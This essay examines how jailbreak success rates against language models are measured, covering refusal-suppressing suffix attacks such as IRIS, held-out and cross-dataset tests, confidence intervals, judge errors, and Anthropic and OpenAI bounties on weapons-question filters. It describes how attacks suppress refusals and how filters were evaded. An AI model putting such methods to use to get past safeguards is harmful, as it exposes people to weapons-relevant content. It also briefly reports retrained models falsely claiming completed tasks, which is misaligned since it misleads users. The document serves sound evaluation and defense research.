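In *Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*, Huang, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested their method, IRIS, on both a split of AdvBench and a different dataset. IRIS changes the loss that guides the search so that, besides making a compliant answer more likely, the search lowers the model's activations along the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues found. It can guide GCG, which starts from arbitrary tokens, or AutoDAN, which starts from a hand-written jailbreak prompt and edits it.

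One study made one suffix for each of 50 AdvBench behaviors, using only Llama 3 8B. It then tried all 50 suffixes on all 50 behaviors, kept the one that worked most often, and scored it on 50 other AdvBench behaviors.

The first 50 behaviors are both training and validation behaviors, since the search used them one at a time and the researchers then used them together to choose a suffix. The second 50 influenced neither step. This avoids the problem in LARGO, where the stopping rule apparently used the test prompts. But if the first 50 are a typical sample of AdvBench, they probably include other versions of more than half of the second 50.

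With the AutoDAN version, the chosen suffix succeeded on 76% of the held-out behaviors on GPT-4o, while the 50 individual suffixes succeeded on only 54% of the behaviors they were made for. This is probably because many of the individual searches produced weak suffixes, which the selection step discarded. *Stronger Universal and Transfer Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* (2024), an earlier workshop version, reports a score of 82% for the best suffix on the training behaviors, but it is not entirely clear which model this refers to. If it is also GPT-4o, the generalization gap is six points, or three behaviors out of 50.

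For the second test, Huang and colleagues attached the same suffixes to HarmBench's 200 plain requests. The table gives the results for the AutoDAN version of IRIS, all scored by Meta's Llama Guard 2.

| Target model | Chosen suffix, AdvBench | Chosen suffix, HarmBench | Any of 50 suffixes, AdvBench | Any of 50 suffixes, HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 90% | 83% | 96% | 99% |
| GPT-4o mini | 86% | 58% | 90% | 80% |
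| GPT-4o | 76% | 44% | 86% | 80% |
| o1-mini | 54% | 36% | 88% | 86% |
| GPT-4 | 52% | 32% | Not reported | 54% |

The chosen suffix lost between 7 and 32 points on the new dataset. Part of the loss could be specific to transfer, since the target models date from 2023 and 2024 and the suffix came from a different model. But the target model is the same in both columns, and the 32-point drop on GPT-4o is far larger than the six-point gap within AdvBench. The any-suffix scores hardly changed, so the 50 suffixes as a group still worked on the HarmBench requests, and much of the loss may have come from choosing a suffix that suited AdvBench. However, a request counts as a failure only if all 50 suffixes fail on it, so the any-suffix score can stay high even if every suffix becomes weaker. Reporting only that score would have hidden the drop.

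### What lies behind 74% and 25%

The workshop version of IRIS reports success rates of 74% on AdvBench and 25% on HarmBench against Llama-3-RR, a version of Llama 3 8B that other researchers had hardened with a defense called circuit breakers, or representation rerouting. It presents the two rates side by side, as if the same attack were two thirds less successful on HarmBench.

According to the 2025 paper, the 74% is for a suffix from IRIS with GCG, and the 25% is for one from IRIS with AutoDAN, which scored 46% on AdvBench. Llama Guard 2 judged the AdvBench answers, while HarmBench's own classifier judged the others. The 49-point difference therefore reflects changes in suffix, judge and requests.

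With the same version of the attack, the success rate on Llama-3-RR drops 21 points, from 46% to 25%, though the two figures still come from different judges. On the five OpenAI models, HarmBench's classifier scored the HarmBench answers between 6 points lower and 15 points higher than Llama Guard 2 did, and higher on four of the five. If Llama-3-RR followed the same pattern, using a single judge would probably have shown a drop somewhat larger than 21 points. So the attack does lose success on this hardened model, but by about as much as on GPT-4o or GPT-4, and by much less than the two headline figures suggest.

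### When the new dataset changes the judge's errors

The same judge can make more mistakes on one dataset than on another. Huang and colleagues found that Llama Guard 2 often passes fake news articles and hateful political speeches as safe. The same attack would therefore get a lower ASR on a dataset with more of these requests. They corrected such errors by hand in their AdvBench scoring. If they didn't do the same for the 200 HarmBench requests, part of the drop in the table comes from the judge's mistakes.

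String matching has a similar weakness. *Don't Say No* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2024), which presents an attack that also suppresses refusals, describes a reply that gave firearms instructions but was counted as a refusal. The reply had repeated a word from the request that was on the list of refusal phrases. This judge would therefore count more failed attacks on a dataset whose requests often contain "illegally" than on one whose requests leave it out. The paper combines three automatic judges to reduce such errors and reports that its attack works on a range of models and datasets.

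Changing the dataset doesn't always lower the score. Huang and colleagues also made ordinary GCG suffixes on Llama 2 7B, chose the one that scored best on 50 AdvBench behaviors (88%), and tried it on 50 requests from a separate dataset of toxic content, where it scored 80%. On four other models, the same suffix gained or lost no more than eight points. They take this as support for the claim that the effect can apply to any harmful behavior, but 50 requests from one other dataset can't establish that. The result does show that the size of the loss depends on the second dataset, so a single cross-dataset score reflects that dataset as much as the attack.

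### Requests of another form

Most of HarmBench's plain requests, like most of AdvBench's, are single sentences that openly ask for something harmful. A suffix trained on one list can therefore work on the other without being tested on long requests, requests with background documents, or specialist questions with no stated bad intent.

A researcher could run a stricter test with FAR.AI's requests by building a template on the general half, Propensity, and scoring it on the technical half, DeepHarm. Success would be better evidence that the template works broadly than success on another list of one-sentence requests, because the two halves differ in both wording and difficulty.

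A jailbreak might fail on a held-out question because the model doesn't know the answer, even if the attack transfers. To check this on an open model, the researcher could remove the refusal direction, ask the held-out questions without the jailbreak, and drop those the model still can't answer.

The judge also has to tell a correct technical answer from an invented one. Kabir and Tiganj found that the models they retrained by reinforcement learning claimed to have completed tasks they had no means of doing, and made up facts about things that don't exist. A jailbroken model might likewise invent an answer to a question beyond its knowledge, and a judge that checks only for compliance would count that answer as a success.

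The jailbreak in Kabir and Tiganj's retrained models also worked across subjects but not across forms of prompt. When they added an instruction to reflect on safety standards before answering, the average harmfulness score on AdvBench fell from 5.00 to 1.00, the lowest possible, for the retrained Qwen model and from 5.00 to 2.70 for the retrained Llama model. The instruction left the subject of every request unchanged, so a test that varied only the subject could not have found this weakness.

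## How much can 10, 50 or 100 behaviors show?

Held-out behaviors are a sample, even when none of them resembles a training behavior. If an attack succeeds on 84 of 100, another 100 requests from the same population would probably give a slightly different score. A confidence interval gives a range of success rates across the whole population that fit the observed score reasonably well. If the test were repeated many times with new samples, about 95% of the intervals calculated at the 95% level should contain the true rate.

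### Intervals for 84 of 100 and 10 of 10

The textbook method adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors:

score ± 1.96 × √( score × (1 − score) / n )

If an attack succeeds on 84 of 100 requests, the interval is 77% to 91%. The method fails at the extremes, because an attack that succeeds on 10 of 10 has a standard error of zero and an interval from 100% to 100%, but ten requests can't prove that an attack never fails.

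*Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), an audit of jailbreak defenses, uses the Wilson interval for this reason, since several of its rates are near 0 or 1. Wilson's method considers every possible breadth, works out how much scores would vary at that breadth, and keeps the values for which the observed score lies within 1.96 standard errors. With p for the score and z = 1.96, the interval is:

[ p + z²/2n ± z × √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / ( 1 + z²/n )

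For 84 of 100, this gives 76% to 90%. The same score on half as many behaviors, 42 of 50, gives 71% to 92%.

The calculation is simpler for a perfect score. An attack with breadth b succeeds on all of n independent requests with probability bⁿ. The one-sided 95% lower confidence limit on b is the value that makes this probability 5%, which is 0.05^(1/n). The same reasoning gives an upper limit when every attempt fails.

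| Behaviors | 95% interval for a score of 80% | Lower limit after a perfect score | Upper limit after no successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 49% to 94% | 74% | 26% |
| 50 | 67% to 89% | 94% | 6% |
| 100 | 71% to 87% | 97% | 3% |
| 400 | 76% to 84% | 99.3% | 0.7% |

Ten successes in ten tries support only the claim that the attack works on more than about 74% of requests. An attack that works on 90% of requests has just a 35% chance of succeeding on all ten. Zero successes in ten tries is compatible with an attack that works on a quarter of all requests.

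The width of a confidence interval shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as many behaviors. *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming* (2025) calculates that estimating an ASR to within five percentage points at 95% confidence takes 384 attacks. That figure is for attacks rather than behaviors, but the same formula applies.

Measuring attacks that almost never work takes far larger sets. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that if 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, produce no harmful answers, the upper limit on the success rate is 0.57%, or about one in 174. If the true rate were one in 1,000, there would still be a 59% chance of seeing no harmful answers to 520 prompts. An attacker who can send thousands of requests may care about rates this low.

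### Comparing two scores

The difference between two scores is less certain than either score. Zou and colleagues' shared suffix scored four points lower on 100 held-out behaviors than on its 25 training behaviors. If we treat both sets as random samples, the 95% interval for that gap runs from about −11 to 19 points.

Researchers can compare two attacks more precisely by testing both on the same behaviors. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a guide from Anthropic to the statistics of model evaluations, Miller (2024) recommends computing the difference between the two scores on each item, here each behavior, and then the standard error of those differences. This removes the variation that arises because some behaviors are hard for both attacks.

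Suppose attack A succeeds on 84 of 100 behaviors and attack B on 76. If we treat the results as separate samples, A leads by 8 points, give or take 11. If the two attacks' results have a correlation of 0.5, pairing them by behavior narrows the margin to just under 8 points, which is barely enough to distinguish A's lead from chance. This calculation requires the result for each behavior, so researchers need to publish those as well as the totals.

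Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak Distillation*, measured how often benchmarks can distinguish between models. They ran each benchmark on ten models and computed a 95% interval for each model's attack success rate by recalculating it on many random resamples of the results (bootstrapping). On HarmBench, the intervals didn't overlap for 34 of the 45 pairs of models (75.6%). Overlapping intervals don't prove that two models are equal, and a paired test might have separated more pairs.

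### How many requests a threshold test needs

To call an attack universal, a researcher may want to show that its breadth is above a threshold, such as 75%. Timm and colleagues give a sample-size formula for this in the appendix on what a jailbreak costs to find. Let τ be the threshold and δ the margin by which a good attack exceeds it. The test should rarely accept an attack that is only at the threshold, and should usually accept one that exceeds it by δ:

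n = [ ( z₁ × √( τ(1 − τ) ) + z₂ × √( (τ + δ)(1 − τ − δ) ) ) / δ ]²

The constant z₁ is 1.645 for a 5% chance of accepting an attack that is only at the threshold, and z₂ is 0.842 for an 80% chance of accepting one at τ + δ. With τ = 0.75 and δ = 0.10:

n = [ ( 1.645 × 0.433 + 0.842 × 0.357 ) / 0.10 ]² ≈ 102.6

It takes 441 requests to tell a breadth of 80% from one of 75%, 103 to tell 85% from 75%, and only 21 to tell 95% from 75%. Ten requests are too few to show that any attack's breadth is above 75%, because an attack with a breadth of exactly 75% would succeed on all ten 5.6% of the time.

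The formula presumes a passing score well above 75%. For the 5% and 80% figures to hold, an attack has to succeed on at least 85 of the 103 requests, or 82.5%. In their cost model, however, Timm and colleagues count an attack as confirmed at 75%, or 78 of 103. An attack with a breadth of exactly 75% would reach 78 nearly half the time. (The model marks down middling success rates first, which lowers this to a little over a third.)

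The actual tests used a similar rule, with a final threshold of 54 out of 72 requests (75%). A score of exactly 54 has a 95% interval of 64% to 84%. An attack would need 61 of 72 to show that its breadth exceeds 75% at the 5% level. The leaderboard's rule is still consistent with its own definition of a universal jailbreak, which is based on measured ASR.

### A hundred requests in twenty groups

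These calculations treat requests as independent draws, but many behavior sets contain groups of similar requests, which provide less information than unrelated ones.

Kaur applies a standard correction from survey research, called the design effect. If each group has m requests and the results within a group have correlation ρ, then:

effective sample size = n / [ 1 + (m − 1) × ρ ]

The correlation is zero if the requests in a group succeed and fail independently, and one if they always succeed or fail together. For 100 requests in 20 groups of five, with a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3, so they carry about as much information as 33 independent requests. A score of 84% then has an interval of roughly 68% to 93%, compared with 76% to 90% if all 100 were independent.

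Kaur warns that using the effective sample size in the usual formulas gives only a first approximation, and recommends modeling the clustering for formal reporting.

Adding more requests to the same groups barely helps. At the same correlation, 1,000 requests in 20 groups of 50 provide only as much information as 39 unrelated requests, so 100 unrelated requests would provide far more.

Consider a random sample of 100 requests from AdvBench. If its roughly 500 requests cover 58 distinct behaviors, each equally common, then the average request in the sample appears alongside about 1.5 other versions of the same behavior. With a correlation of 0.5 between versions, the 100 requests would give about as much information as 57 independent ones. Nobody has measured this correlation for the shared suffixes, and it could differ between attacks.

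For ordinary evaluations, Miller gives a formula that estimates the effect from the results themselves. It starts with the usual standard error and adds a term for each pair of questions in the same group. The term is positive when both scores lie on the same side of the average:

clustered SE² = usual SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

Here sᵢ and sⱼ are the scores on two different questions from the same group, s̄ is the average score, and the sum covers every such pair in both orders. The clustered standard error for Anthropic models was about three times the usual one on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage. It was 1.9 times the usual one on MGSM, which has the same math problems in several languages, and 1.1 times on RACE-H, another reading test.

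Whether to cluster standard errors depends on the population being studied. The econometrics paper *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* (2017) points out that clustered standard errors presume that the population contains groups beyond those in the sample. For example, FAR.AI's technical requests about each field cover six subfields. If a researcher is interested only in those six, clustering by subfield would overstate the uncertainty. If the six stand in for a whole field, such as biology, the correction is necessary, and six groups are very few.

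### Asking each request many times

To even out the variation in a model's answers, a researcher might send each request ten times and average the results. Miller splits the variance of an average score into two parts:

variance = ( variance between questions + variance between answers / K ) / n

Asking each of n questions K times reduces only the part of the average score's variance that comes from getting different answers to the same question. In Miller's example, where the chance of success on a question is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, collecting two answers per question instead of one reduces the total variance by a third, and further repeats can reduce it by at most two thirds.

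In this example, 100 requests with ten answers each give a standard error of 3.2 points. Using 1,000 different requests with one answer each gives the same number of responses but a standard error of 1.6 points. Treating the first set as 1,000 independent results would also give 1.6 points, half the correct figure.

Reports don't always make clear whether they are counting prompts or responses. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which Kaur discusses, reports that the model gave a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal on four of 328 held-out prompts. The 95% interval for the share of such prompts is 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, and the card doesn't report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful, though it mentions that one of the four prompts worked in about half of its samples. So a reader can estimate the share of prompts that sometimes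 work, but not the chance that a single response is harmful.

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) lists three sources of randomness in an attack success rate (ASR): generating the attack, running the model and judging the answers. A Wilson interval computed from one answer per request accounts for randomness in the choice of requests and in the model's answers, but not for differences between suffix searches. Those differences were large among Ben-Tov and colleagues' 1,200 suffixes.

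### Choosing among a thousand candidates

Researchers often test many candidate attacks on a few requests and keep the ones that do well. FAR.AI's first screen, for example, required four successes out of eight. Suppose 1,000 candidates each have a breadth of 25%. Each has an 11.4% chance of succeeding on at least four of eight requests, so about 114 will pass by luck. The candidates that pass score 54% on the screen on average, although they are no better than those that failed.

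If some candidates are good, the screen doesn't separate them from weak ones that got lucky. Suppose ten of the 1,000 candidates have a breadth of 80% and the other 990 have 25%. About ten good candidates and 113 weak ones pass the screen. Testing them all on 24 new requests and keeping those that succeed on at least 12 leaves all ten good candidates and probably only one weak one. The second test works because its requests weren't used in the screen.

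If the researcher includes the eight screening requests in the final score, luck in the screen inflates the scores of the candidates that passed. Candidates with a true breadth of 25% succeed on an average of 2 of the eight requests, but those that pass the screen average 4.28. The table shows the average final score of this second group.

| Requests in the final test | Of which from the screen | Average final score of survivors |
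|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 48% |
| 20 | 8 | 36% |
| 72 | 8 | 28% |
| Any number | None | 25% |

The bias from reusing screening requests equals the share of requests reused times the amount by which the screen overstated the candidate's breadth. For a set of 72, the bias is three points. It is smaller for good candidates because they need little luck to pass a lenient screen. FAR.AI's cost model reuses its eight screening samples.

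Fresh requests remove the bias from the screen, but testing many finalists can still lead to wrong acceptances. If 20 finalists all have a breadth of exactly 75%, a test with a 5% chance of wrongly accepting each one will accept one of them on average. To keep the chance of any wrong acceptance near 5%, the researcher can lower the chance for each finalist to 0.25%. By the sample-size formula, each finalist would then need 230 requests instead of 103.

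The problem is worse with a short list. If an attacker tries 1,000 candidates that each work on 60% of requests, about six will succeed on every request in a list of ten.

Choosing prompts by how well they work doesn't inflate the final score if the final test is separate. Zhang and colleagues built new benchmarks by running published attacks on four small open models and keeping the 500 prompts that worked on the most models. On ten other models, these prompts had an average attack success rate of 81.8%, compared with 53.1% for 500 prompts chosen at random from the same pool. Luck on the four models can't explain the gain, because their results weren't counted in the final score. However, only the models were new in this test, since all the prompts came from the same 200 HarmBench requests.

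Publishing only the best candidate also leaves out the others' results. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) compares the best configuration's score with a measure of the combined coverage of all the tested configurations. The gap was 18 to 33 points across two families of attack and three models. As with the any-suffix scores earlier, the two figures measure different things, so a confidence interval around one doesn't describe the other.

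### How the judge's mistakes change the score

Larger samples reduce random error but do nothing about a judge that is systematically wrong. If the FAR.AI judge's pooled error rates (it missed 23.6% of real jailbreaks and accepted 2.3% of failures) held for every response, an attack with a true breadth of 75% would have an expected score of:

0.764 × 75% + 0.023 × 25% ≈ 58%

We can reverse the calculation to correct a measured score:

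breadth = ( measured ASR − false-positive rate ) / ( true-positive rate − false-positive rate )

By this formula, a measured 75% would correspond to a true breadth of 98%, so FAR.AI's bar would be far stricter than it looks. The correction is uncertain, though. The 95% interval for the miss rate is 18.7% to 29.3%, so a measured 58% could correspond to a true breadth of about 70% to 81%. That range leaves out the uncertainty from sampling the requests.

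There are several reasons to doubt that the rates are uniform, including that they appear to vary by field. The last column of this table applies each field's own rates to an attack with a true breadth of 75%.

| Field | Real jailbreaks missed (95% interval) | Failures accepted | Expected score at a true 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | 33.3% (23% to 46%) | 0% | 50% |
| Chemical | 19.0% (10% to 33%) | 7.6% | 63% |
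| Cyber | 11.4% (5% to 24%) | 0% | 66% |
| Explosives | 26.9% (17% to 40%) | 1.2% | 55% |
| Radiological and nuclear | 22.9% (13% to 37%) | 2.2% | 58% |

Each miss rate comes from only 42 to 60 real jailbreaks, so some of the variation between fields is probably chance. But if the biology figure is right, even a perfect attack would average only 67% in biology, below the 75% bar. The ten universal biology templates on Grok 4.3 suggest that the judge misses a smaller share of strong templates' successes.

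How Timm and colleagues sampled the responses also matters. For Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, they picked 400 responses so that the judge had accepted about half. In total, human labelers found six failures among the 194 accepted responses and 58 real jailbreaks among the 206 rejected ones. If those two shares (3% and 28%) stayed the same for every attack, a true success rate of 75% would give a measured score of 68%, not 58%. The same labels therefore support two quite different corrections, depending on which error rates we hold fixed.

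Neither assumption can be right everywhere. For the other two models in the validation, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, labelers checked 200 responses and found no real jailbreaks, so a rejected response from those models clearly doesn't have a 28% chance of being a jailbreak. Without real jailbreaks in the sample, we also can't estimate how many the judge would miss. Kaur recommends testing an evaluation procedure on a model known to be vulnerable (a positive control) before giving much weight to a null result. Here, the control could be a set of real jailbreaks written in the style of these models.

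The human labelers were red-teamers, not specialists in weapons or biology. Timm and colleagues also re-examined only the 84 cases where the judge and the first human label disagreed. This reduced the miss rate from 28.5% to 23.6% and the false-positive rate from 2.9% to 2.3%. Reviewing only disagreements can lower these rates but can't raise them, because it leaves out cases where the human and the judge were both wrong.

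A judge's errors can also differ between the models or attacks that a study compares. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, a judge is 80% accurate on each of two models, and the attack truly succeeds half the time on both. The expected ASR is 60% on one and 46% on the other, only because the judge makes a different mix of false positives and false negatives on each. They note that gibberish suffixes may lead models to write confused answers that judges mistake for successes. This could make a suffix look broader than a template.

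The choice of judge can matter far more than the number of requests. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested eight attacks on three open models, using a 50-request subset of AdvBench without near-duplicates. One attack translated the requests into languages that are rare in training data and translated the answers back. It succeeded in 144 of 150 cases (96.0%) under keyword matching, which counts any answer without a refusal phrase as a success, but in only four (2.7%) under a judge that also scored how specific and convincing the answers were.

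If the 150 cases were independent, the intervals would be 92% to 98% and 1% to 7%, which are narrow and far apart. The researchers read 50 of the final answers and found that 31 just translated the request back into English. They don't claim statistical significance for their comparisons and haven't validated the stricter judge in this setting, but keyword matching clearly counted many failures as successes.

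False positives also accumulate when a request counts as broken if any of several answers is judged harmful. With a 2.3% false-positive rate and independent errors, a model that always refuses would appear broken on 21% of requests after ten tries and 90% after 100. Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 7B each of the 50 requests 100 times with no attack. Keyword matching found at least one success for every request, the stricter judge for half, and one researcher's informal reading for about 42%.

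FAR.AI's baseline test is evidence that the judge makes fewer false positives on plain refusals. Even with ten tries per request, the judge found an answer in only 17 of the 1,440 combinations of request and model. A false positive rate of 2.3% per response, with independent errors, would have produced about 300 such combinations. The judge probably makes most of its false positives on the muddled answers that jailbreaks tend to produce, and an ASR depends on those answers.

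### No list of all harmful requests

Nobody can draw a random sample of harmful requests, because there is no sampling frame for them, meaning a complete or nearly complete list like the list of residents a pollster draws names from. To deal with this, Miller assumes that the questions in an evaluation come from a "hypothetical, infinite, unseen" population. The intervals in this section make the same assumption, and they describe only the population that the tested requests could plausibly have come from.

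*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) is guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to ExecutiveGov, a news site about government contracting, it separates benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on a broader population of similar questions. For a jailbreak, a score of 84 out of 100 measures success on those 100 requests almost exactly, apart from the model's randomness and the judge's errors. The interval of 76% to 90% is an estimate for the broader population of similar requests, so it depends on what counts as similar.

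DeepHarm, FAR.AI's technical set, represents a population that is hard to describe, because a model drafted the requests, and people then picked six of every 15 and revised them on experts' advice. An interval computed from these requests applies to other requests that the same process might have produced. Somebody planning an attack might ask for different things, write longer messages and ask follow-up questions.

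An interval measured on one set of requests can be far off for another. On GPT-4o, the IRIS suffix scored 76% on held-out AdvBench behaviors, with an interval of 63% to 86%, and 44% on HarmBench, with an interval of 37% to 51%. Both intervals can be right, since each describes a different kind of request. But a reader who used the AdvBench interval as an estimate for harmful requests in general would have overestimated the HarmBench score by at least 19 points.

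Kaur makes the same point about results with no failures. If a model gives no harmful answers on one distribution of prompts, however many it is tested on, this puts no upper limit on its failure rate under another distribution, because it could fail on exactly the requests that the first almost never contains. Setting a limit requires an assumption about how the two distributions are related, and that assumption can't be calculated from the test results.

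To see how different the distributions might be, Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user messages from a public collection of chats. On two measures of text similarity, the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as they were to the real messages. This shows only that the benchmarks don't resemble ordinary use. Since they aren't supposed to, the more relevant comparison is with messages from people actually trying to misuse a model. Kaur knows of no large public collection of these, and ranks building one above enlarging the existing benchmarks.

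Until such a collection exists, researchers can at least report scores by category, so readers can weight them to match the requests they care about. This takes more behaviors than most sets contain. With ten behaviors in each category, a score of 8 out of 10 has an interval of 49% to 94%, so most differences between categories could be due to chance.

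## What does answering ten hard questions in one field show?

AI companies often test their safeguards against weapons misuse by offering money for one jailbreak that gets detailed answers to all of a short list of difficult questions, usually five to ten. They want to find out whether one attack can work on the whole list, not how broadly it works on average.

### Ten questions and 183 people

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a large test of this kind at Anthropic. The classifiers are filters that Anthropic trains on examples a model generates from written rules about what is allowed and forbidden. To test a prototype, the company ran a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws, through the security company HackerOne.

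Sharma and colleagues gave participants ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and offered up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many questions the jailbreak answered. They invited 405 people, of whom about 183 took an active part, and estimate the total effort at 4,720 hours (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417).

To grade the answers, the researchers first put each question to a version of the model without safety training. A model then turned those answers into a rubric listing the key information they contained. Another model counted how many of the rubric's items appeared in a participant's answer. An answer passed if it scored at least half as much as the average answer from the model without safety training. For most of the program, participants learned which of their answers had passed and could resubmit once.

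Nobody passed on all ten questions. Sharma and colleagues excluded 28 of the 113 reports, and nine of the rest passed on more than six questions. When they required about as much detail as an unguarded model gives, no report passed on more than five, and no participant passed on more than six even with all their reports combined. One report seemed to pass on all ten, but only because a software fault let up to 128 tokens through after the filter had flagged the reply.

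The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, so it was far stricter than a filter the company could have released.

### Eight questions and four versions of the filter

Anthropic repeated the test on more practical filters in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), using eight questions, the same half-detail pass mark and top rewards of $25,000 to $35,000. The researchers call a jailbreak a high-risk vulnerability if it passes on more than five questions.

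| Version of the filter | Queries by participants | Passed on more than five questions | Passed on all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, which judges the reply without seeing the request | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| Single filter that judges the reply together with the request | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Cheaper two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | None at a level of detail similar to an unguarded model |
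| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

The older design has the same structure as the 2025 prototype, but Cunningham and colleagues set it to refuse only 0.07% of ordinary traffic. The four jailbreaks that passed on all eight questions took an average of 27 hours to find, by the participants' own estimates. The average active participant in the first bounty had spent about 26 hours and found nothing comparable. The questions and rewards had also changed, but the prototype's strictness probably explains much of its success.

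Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version, which has the best record of the four, though the numbers are small. If it were no better than the older design, we would expect 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries, with a 12% chance of finding one or none and about a one in three chance of finding no jailbreak that passed on all eight questions. These estimates assume that queries in different rounds are equivalent, which is only roughly true.

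A bounty's result also depends on who takes part. The two-stage version survived its bounty, but Cunningham and colleagues note that expert red-teamers outside the program found universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools. Four months after their paper, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), another Anthropic paper, reported that an automated attack had evaded the company's latest deployed filter on 92% to 100% of 25 harmful biology prompts, depending on the model.

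### The biology bounties

OpenAI's bio bounties began with *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025), a ten-level challenge in biology and chemistry for its ChatGPT agent. The next round, *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025), required a single prompt that gets the model to answer all ten questions from a new chat without triggering OpenAI's moderation system. *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) cut the list to five questions. In July 2026, OpenAI turned the bounty into an ongoing private program, starting with GPT-5.6, and doubled the main reward (OpenAI, 2026).

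Anthropic also has an ongoing program, which it describes in *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026). Participants get free access to a copy of the company's most advanced model with its current filters.

| Program | Questions | What earns the top reward | Top reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 paper | 10 (four types of weapon) | One strategy, half the unguarded detail on each question | $15,000 |
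| Anthropic, 2026 paper | 8 (four types of weapon) | The same, with extra money for more detail | $35,000 |
| OpenAI, GPT-5, September 2025 | 10 (biology and chemistry) | One prompt for all ten | $25,000 |
| Anthropic, ongoing, page dated March 2026 | A set of biology questions | One strategy, with a sliding scale for detail and accuracy | $35,000 |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5, April 2026 | 5 (biology) | One prompt for all five | $25,000, raised to $50,000 in July |
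| OpenAI, GPT-5.6, from July 2026 | A "predefined biosafety challenge" | A universal jailbreak | $50,000 |

Participants in both companies' current programs sign non-disclosure agreements. Anthropic's agreement covers the questions, and OpenAI's terms for the GPT-5.5 round covered prompts, answers and findings. So outsiders can't judge how hard the questions are or learn how close anyone came.

The companies also define a single jailbreak differently. OpenAI asks for one prompt, which is close to a prompt template. Sharma and colleagues accept a "strategy", which can be an automated procedure, and participants could reword each question. In the GPT-5 round, OpenAI also offered $10,000 to the first team that answered all ten questions with several prompts. This prize, like the any-suffix score in Zou and colleagues, depends on what a group of attacks can do together.

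### Everyone had read the questions

Anthropic's participants knew the questions in advance. Sharma and colleagues gave participants all ten, Cunningham and colleagues did the same with eight, and in its ongoing program Anthropic shares the biology questions with everyone it accepts. OpenAI's July 2026 announcement doesn't specify when participants see the questions.

In Anthropic's tests, participants could develop a jailbreak on the same ten questions used to score it. They could try it on each question, read the reply, change the wording and try again. In the first bounty, the grader also told them which answers had passed. A perfect score would show that one strategy can cover those ten questions. It would be much weaker evidence that the strategy works on an eleventh, because the participant may have adjusted it to get past whatever made each of the ten difficult. Even if the ten questions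 were unseen, a perfect score would show only, with 95% confidence, that the jailbreak works on more than about 74% of questions like them.

If every attacker fails, a known list of questions gives better evidence for the safeguards than a hidden one, because seeing the questions makes the attacker's job easier. Anthropic's feedback and low pass mark also made the job easier, which strengthens the evidence. Sharma and colleagues point out that real attackers would usually lack the expertise to tell which answers were good.

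A jailbreak fails the test if it fails on even one question. In the first bounty, more than 30 reports passed on the easiest question and only four on the hardest. If one question is nearly impossible, testers will find no universal jailbreaks, even if the safeguards are weak on the other nine. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the choice of questions matters a lot, and recommend questions that a malicious person would need answered.

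Unseen questions would be most useful after somebody passes. The company could freeze the attack and run it on, say, 50 new questions from the same field to get a held-out attack success rate with a confidence interval. A score of 48 out of 50 would mean that the attacker had found a general weakness, while a score of 20 would mean that much of the first result came from fitting the attack to the original questions. If the jailbreak is a strategy that a person carries out, the company would have to freeze the procedure too, for example by giving the written instructions to someone else and allowing one attempt per question, which would also show whether other people can reuse it.

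Cunningham and colleagues replaced four of the eight questions between rounds and gave participants the old questions and rubrics to help them improve their submissions. They could have tested whether attacks worked on unseen questions by hiding the four new ones until participants submitted a finished attack. Four questions are too few for a precise estimate, but they would have revealed an attack that worked only on familiar questions.

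Sharma and colleagues use "held-out" to describe jailbreak techniques missing from their filters' training data. In an automated test of improved filters, they collected 5,681 jailbreak attempts that used such techniques, all aimed at the same ten chemical weapons questions. The filters blocked over 95% of them. Unlike the held-out tests in earlier sections, this one measures whether the defense generalizes to new attacks, not whether an attack generalizes to new requests.

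### Every step of one task, or most requests in a field

The argument for requiring every answer starts from how a beginner might use a model to make a weapon. Such a person needs help with many steps, can't tell a wrong answer from a right one, and may be stuck if a single step is missing. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model of a process with N steps, each of which has to succeed:

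chance of finishing = (chance of completing one step)ᴺ

The researchers assume that a person completes a step 95% of the time with an answer as detailed as an unguarded model's, 50% of the time with half the detail, and 5% of the time otherwise. They estimate from their best participant's results that an attacker gets full detail on 60% of steps and half the detail on the rest. The chance of completing one step is then 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 50% = 77%. The chance of finishing a ten-step process is 7%, compared with 60% for someone with an unguarded model. For 50 steps, they report that the filters reduce the chance by a factor of about 100,000.

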